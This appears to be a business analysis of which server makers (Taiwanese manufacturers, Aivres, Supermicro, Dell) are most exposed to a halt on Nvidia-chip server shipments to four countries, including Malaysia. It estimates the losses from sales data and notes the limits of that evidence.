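
Taiwanese companies build a large part of the world's AI servers, but the evidence doesn't show which of them had orders for the four countries. Nvidia's figures give a rough idea of the group's exposure. Customers headquartered in Taiwan bought $30.3 billion of its products in the October 2026 quarter. A year earlier, Nvidia estimated that 14% of its data-centre sales to such customers were for end customers based outside the United States and Europe. If the same share applied to all $30.3 billion, those sales would come to about $4.2 billion, spread across buyers in Taiwan, Japan, the Gulf, Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

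Building to order may limit the risk to Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wistron's subsidiary Wiwynn, which mainly make servers for large cloud companies and for brands such as Dell. Many of their machines for Malaysia would go to American companies, which can still receive them. When they build for another brand, that brand may already have bought the server before it gets stuck, and would then bear the cost of holding it.

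Gigabyte and Asus sell servers under their own names, including to smaller cloud operators, which are the customers most likely to need a licence and least likely to have paid in advance. A blocked order of a given size would therefore probably hurt Gigabyte or Asus more than Foxconn. This inference is based on each company's type of business and doesn't show that any of them is holding servers for Southeast Asia.

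Monthly sales figures will help a little in measuring the losses. Companies listed in Taiwan have to publish them by the tenth of the following month, much sooner than Dell or Supermicro reports. November's figures are nearly useless because the halt became public with only five days of the month left. A manufacturer that made 10% of its sales in the four countries and lost all of them from 26 November would report sales for the month about 1.7% lower than otherwise. December's figures, due by 10 January 2027, will cover a full month, so the same manufacturer's sales would be 10% lower.

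Even then, total sales could be misleading. Foxconn's sales include iPhones, and at any of these companies a large delivery to an American customer could offset a missing one to Johor. A fall in December sales would also need to be checked against the company's explanation, because server makers often have a weak month between two generations of Nvidia's chips.

### Which makers are most exposed

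Aivres, a Chinese-owned company in California, has the best-documented sales in Southeast Asia of any server maker. Its recorded exports to the region averaged about $0.7 billion a quarter, though not all of them went to the four countries or contained Nvidia's chips. Being based in the United States doesn't exempt the company's sales from the halt.

Supermicro appears, on the evidence, to be the next most exposed. Reports of the halt mention it, and the case against its founder involves about $2.5 billion of servers that went to a company in Bangkok. If prosecutors are right, those sales were part of a smuggling scheme and shouldn't count as ordinary demand, but they show how much Supermicro equipment one buyer in the region could take.

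There is less evidence of Dell's exposure. The reports name it too, and Fortune (2025) cited an account in The Information that Nvidia had asked both Dell and Supermicro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. This confirms that both companies sell there and that Nvidia was worried about some of the buyers by December 2024. The account gives no amounts, so the dollar value of Dell's held orders could be higher than Supermicro's and Dell could still suffer less from them.

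| Server maker | Evidence of sales to the region | Ability to carry held servers |
|---|---|---|
| Aivres | At least $5.6bn over 23 months, all Southeast Asia | Unknown |
| Supermicro | Named in the stop; about $2.5bn of servers in a criminal case | Weaker: $6.9bn of cash, operations consuming cash |
| Dell | Named in the stop; asked to check customers | Stronger: $4.5bn of operating cash flow in a quarter |
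| Gigabyte, Asus | Inferred from the customers they serve | Not compared |
| Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn | Known only for Taiwanese makers as a group | Not compared |

The order of the first three reflects how much outsiders know about their sales, and journalists and prosecutors have scrutinized Aivres and Supermicro most. A Taiwanese manufacturer could have more servers waiting to ship to Johor than any of them.
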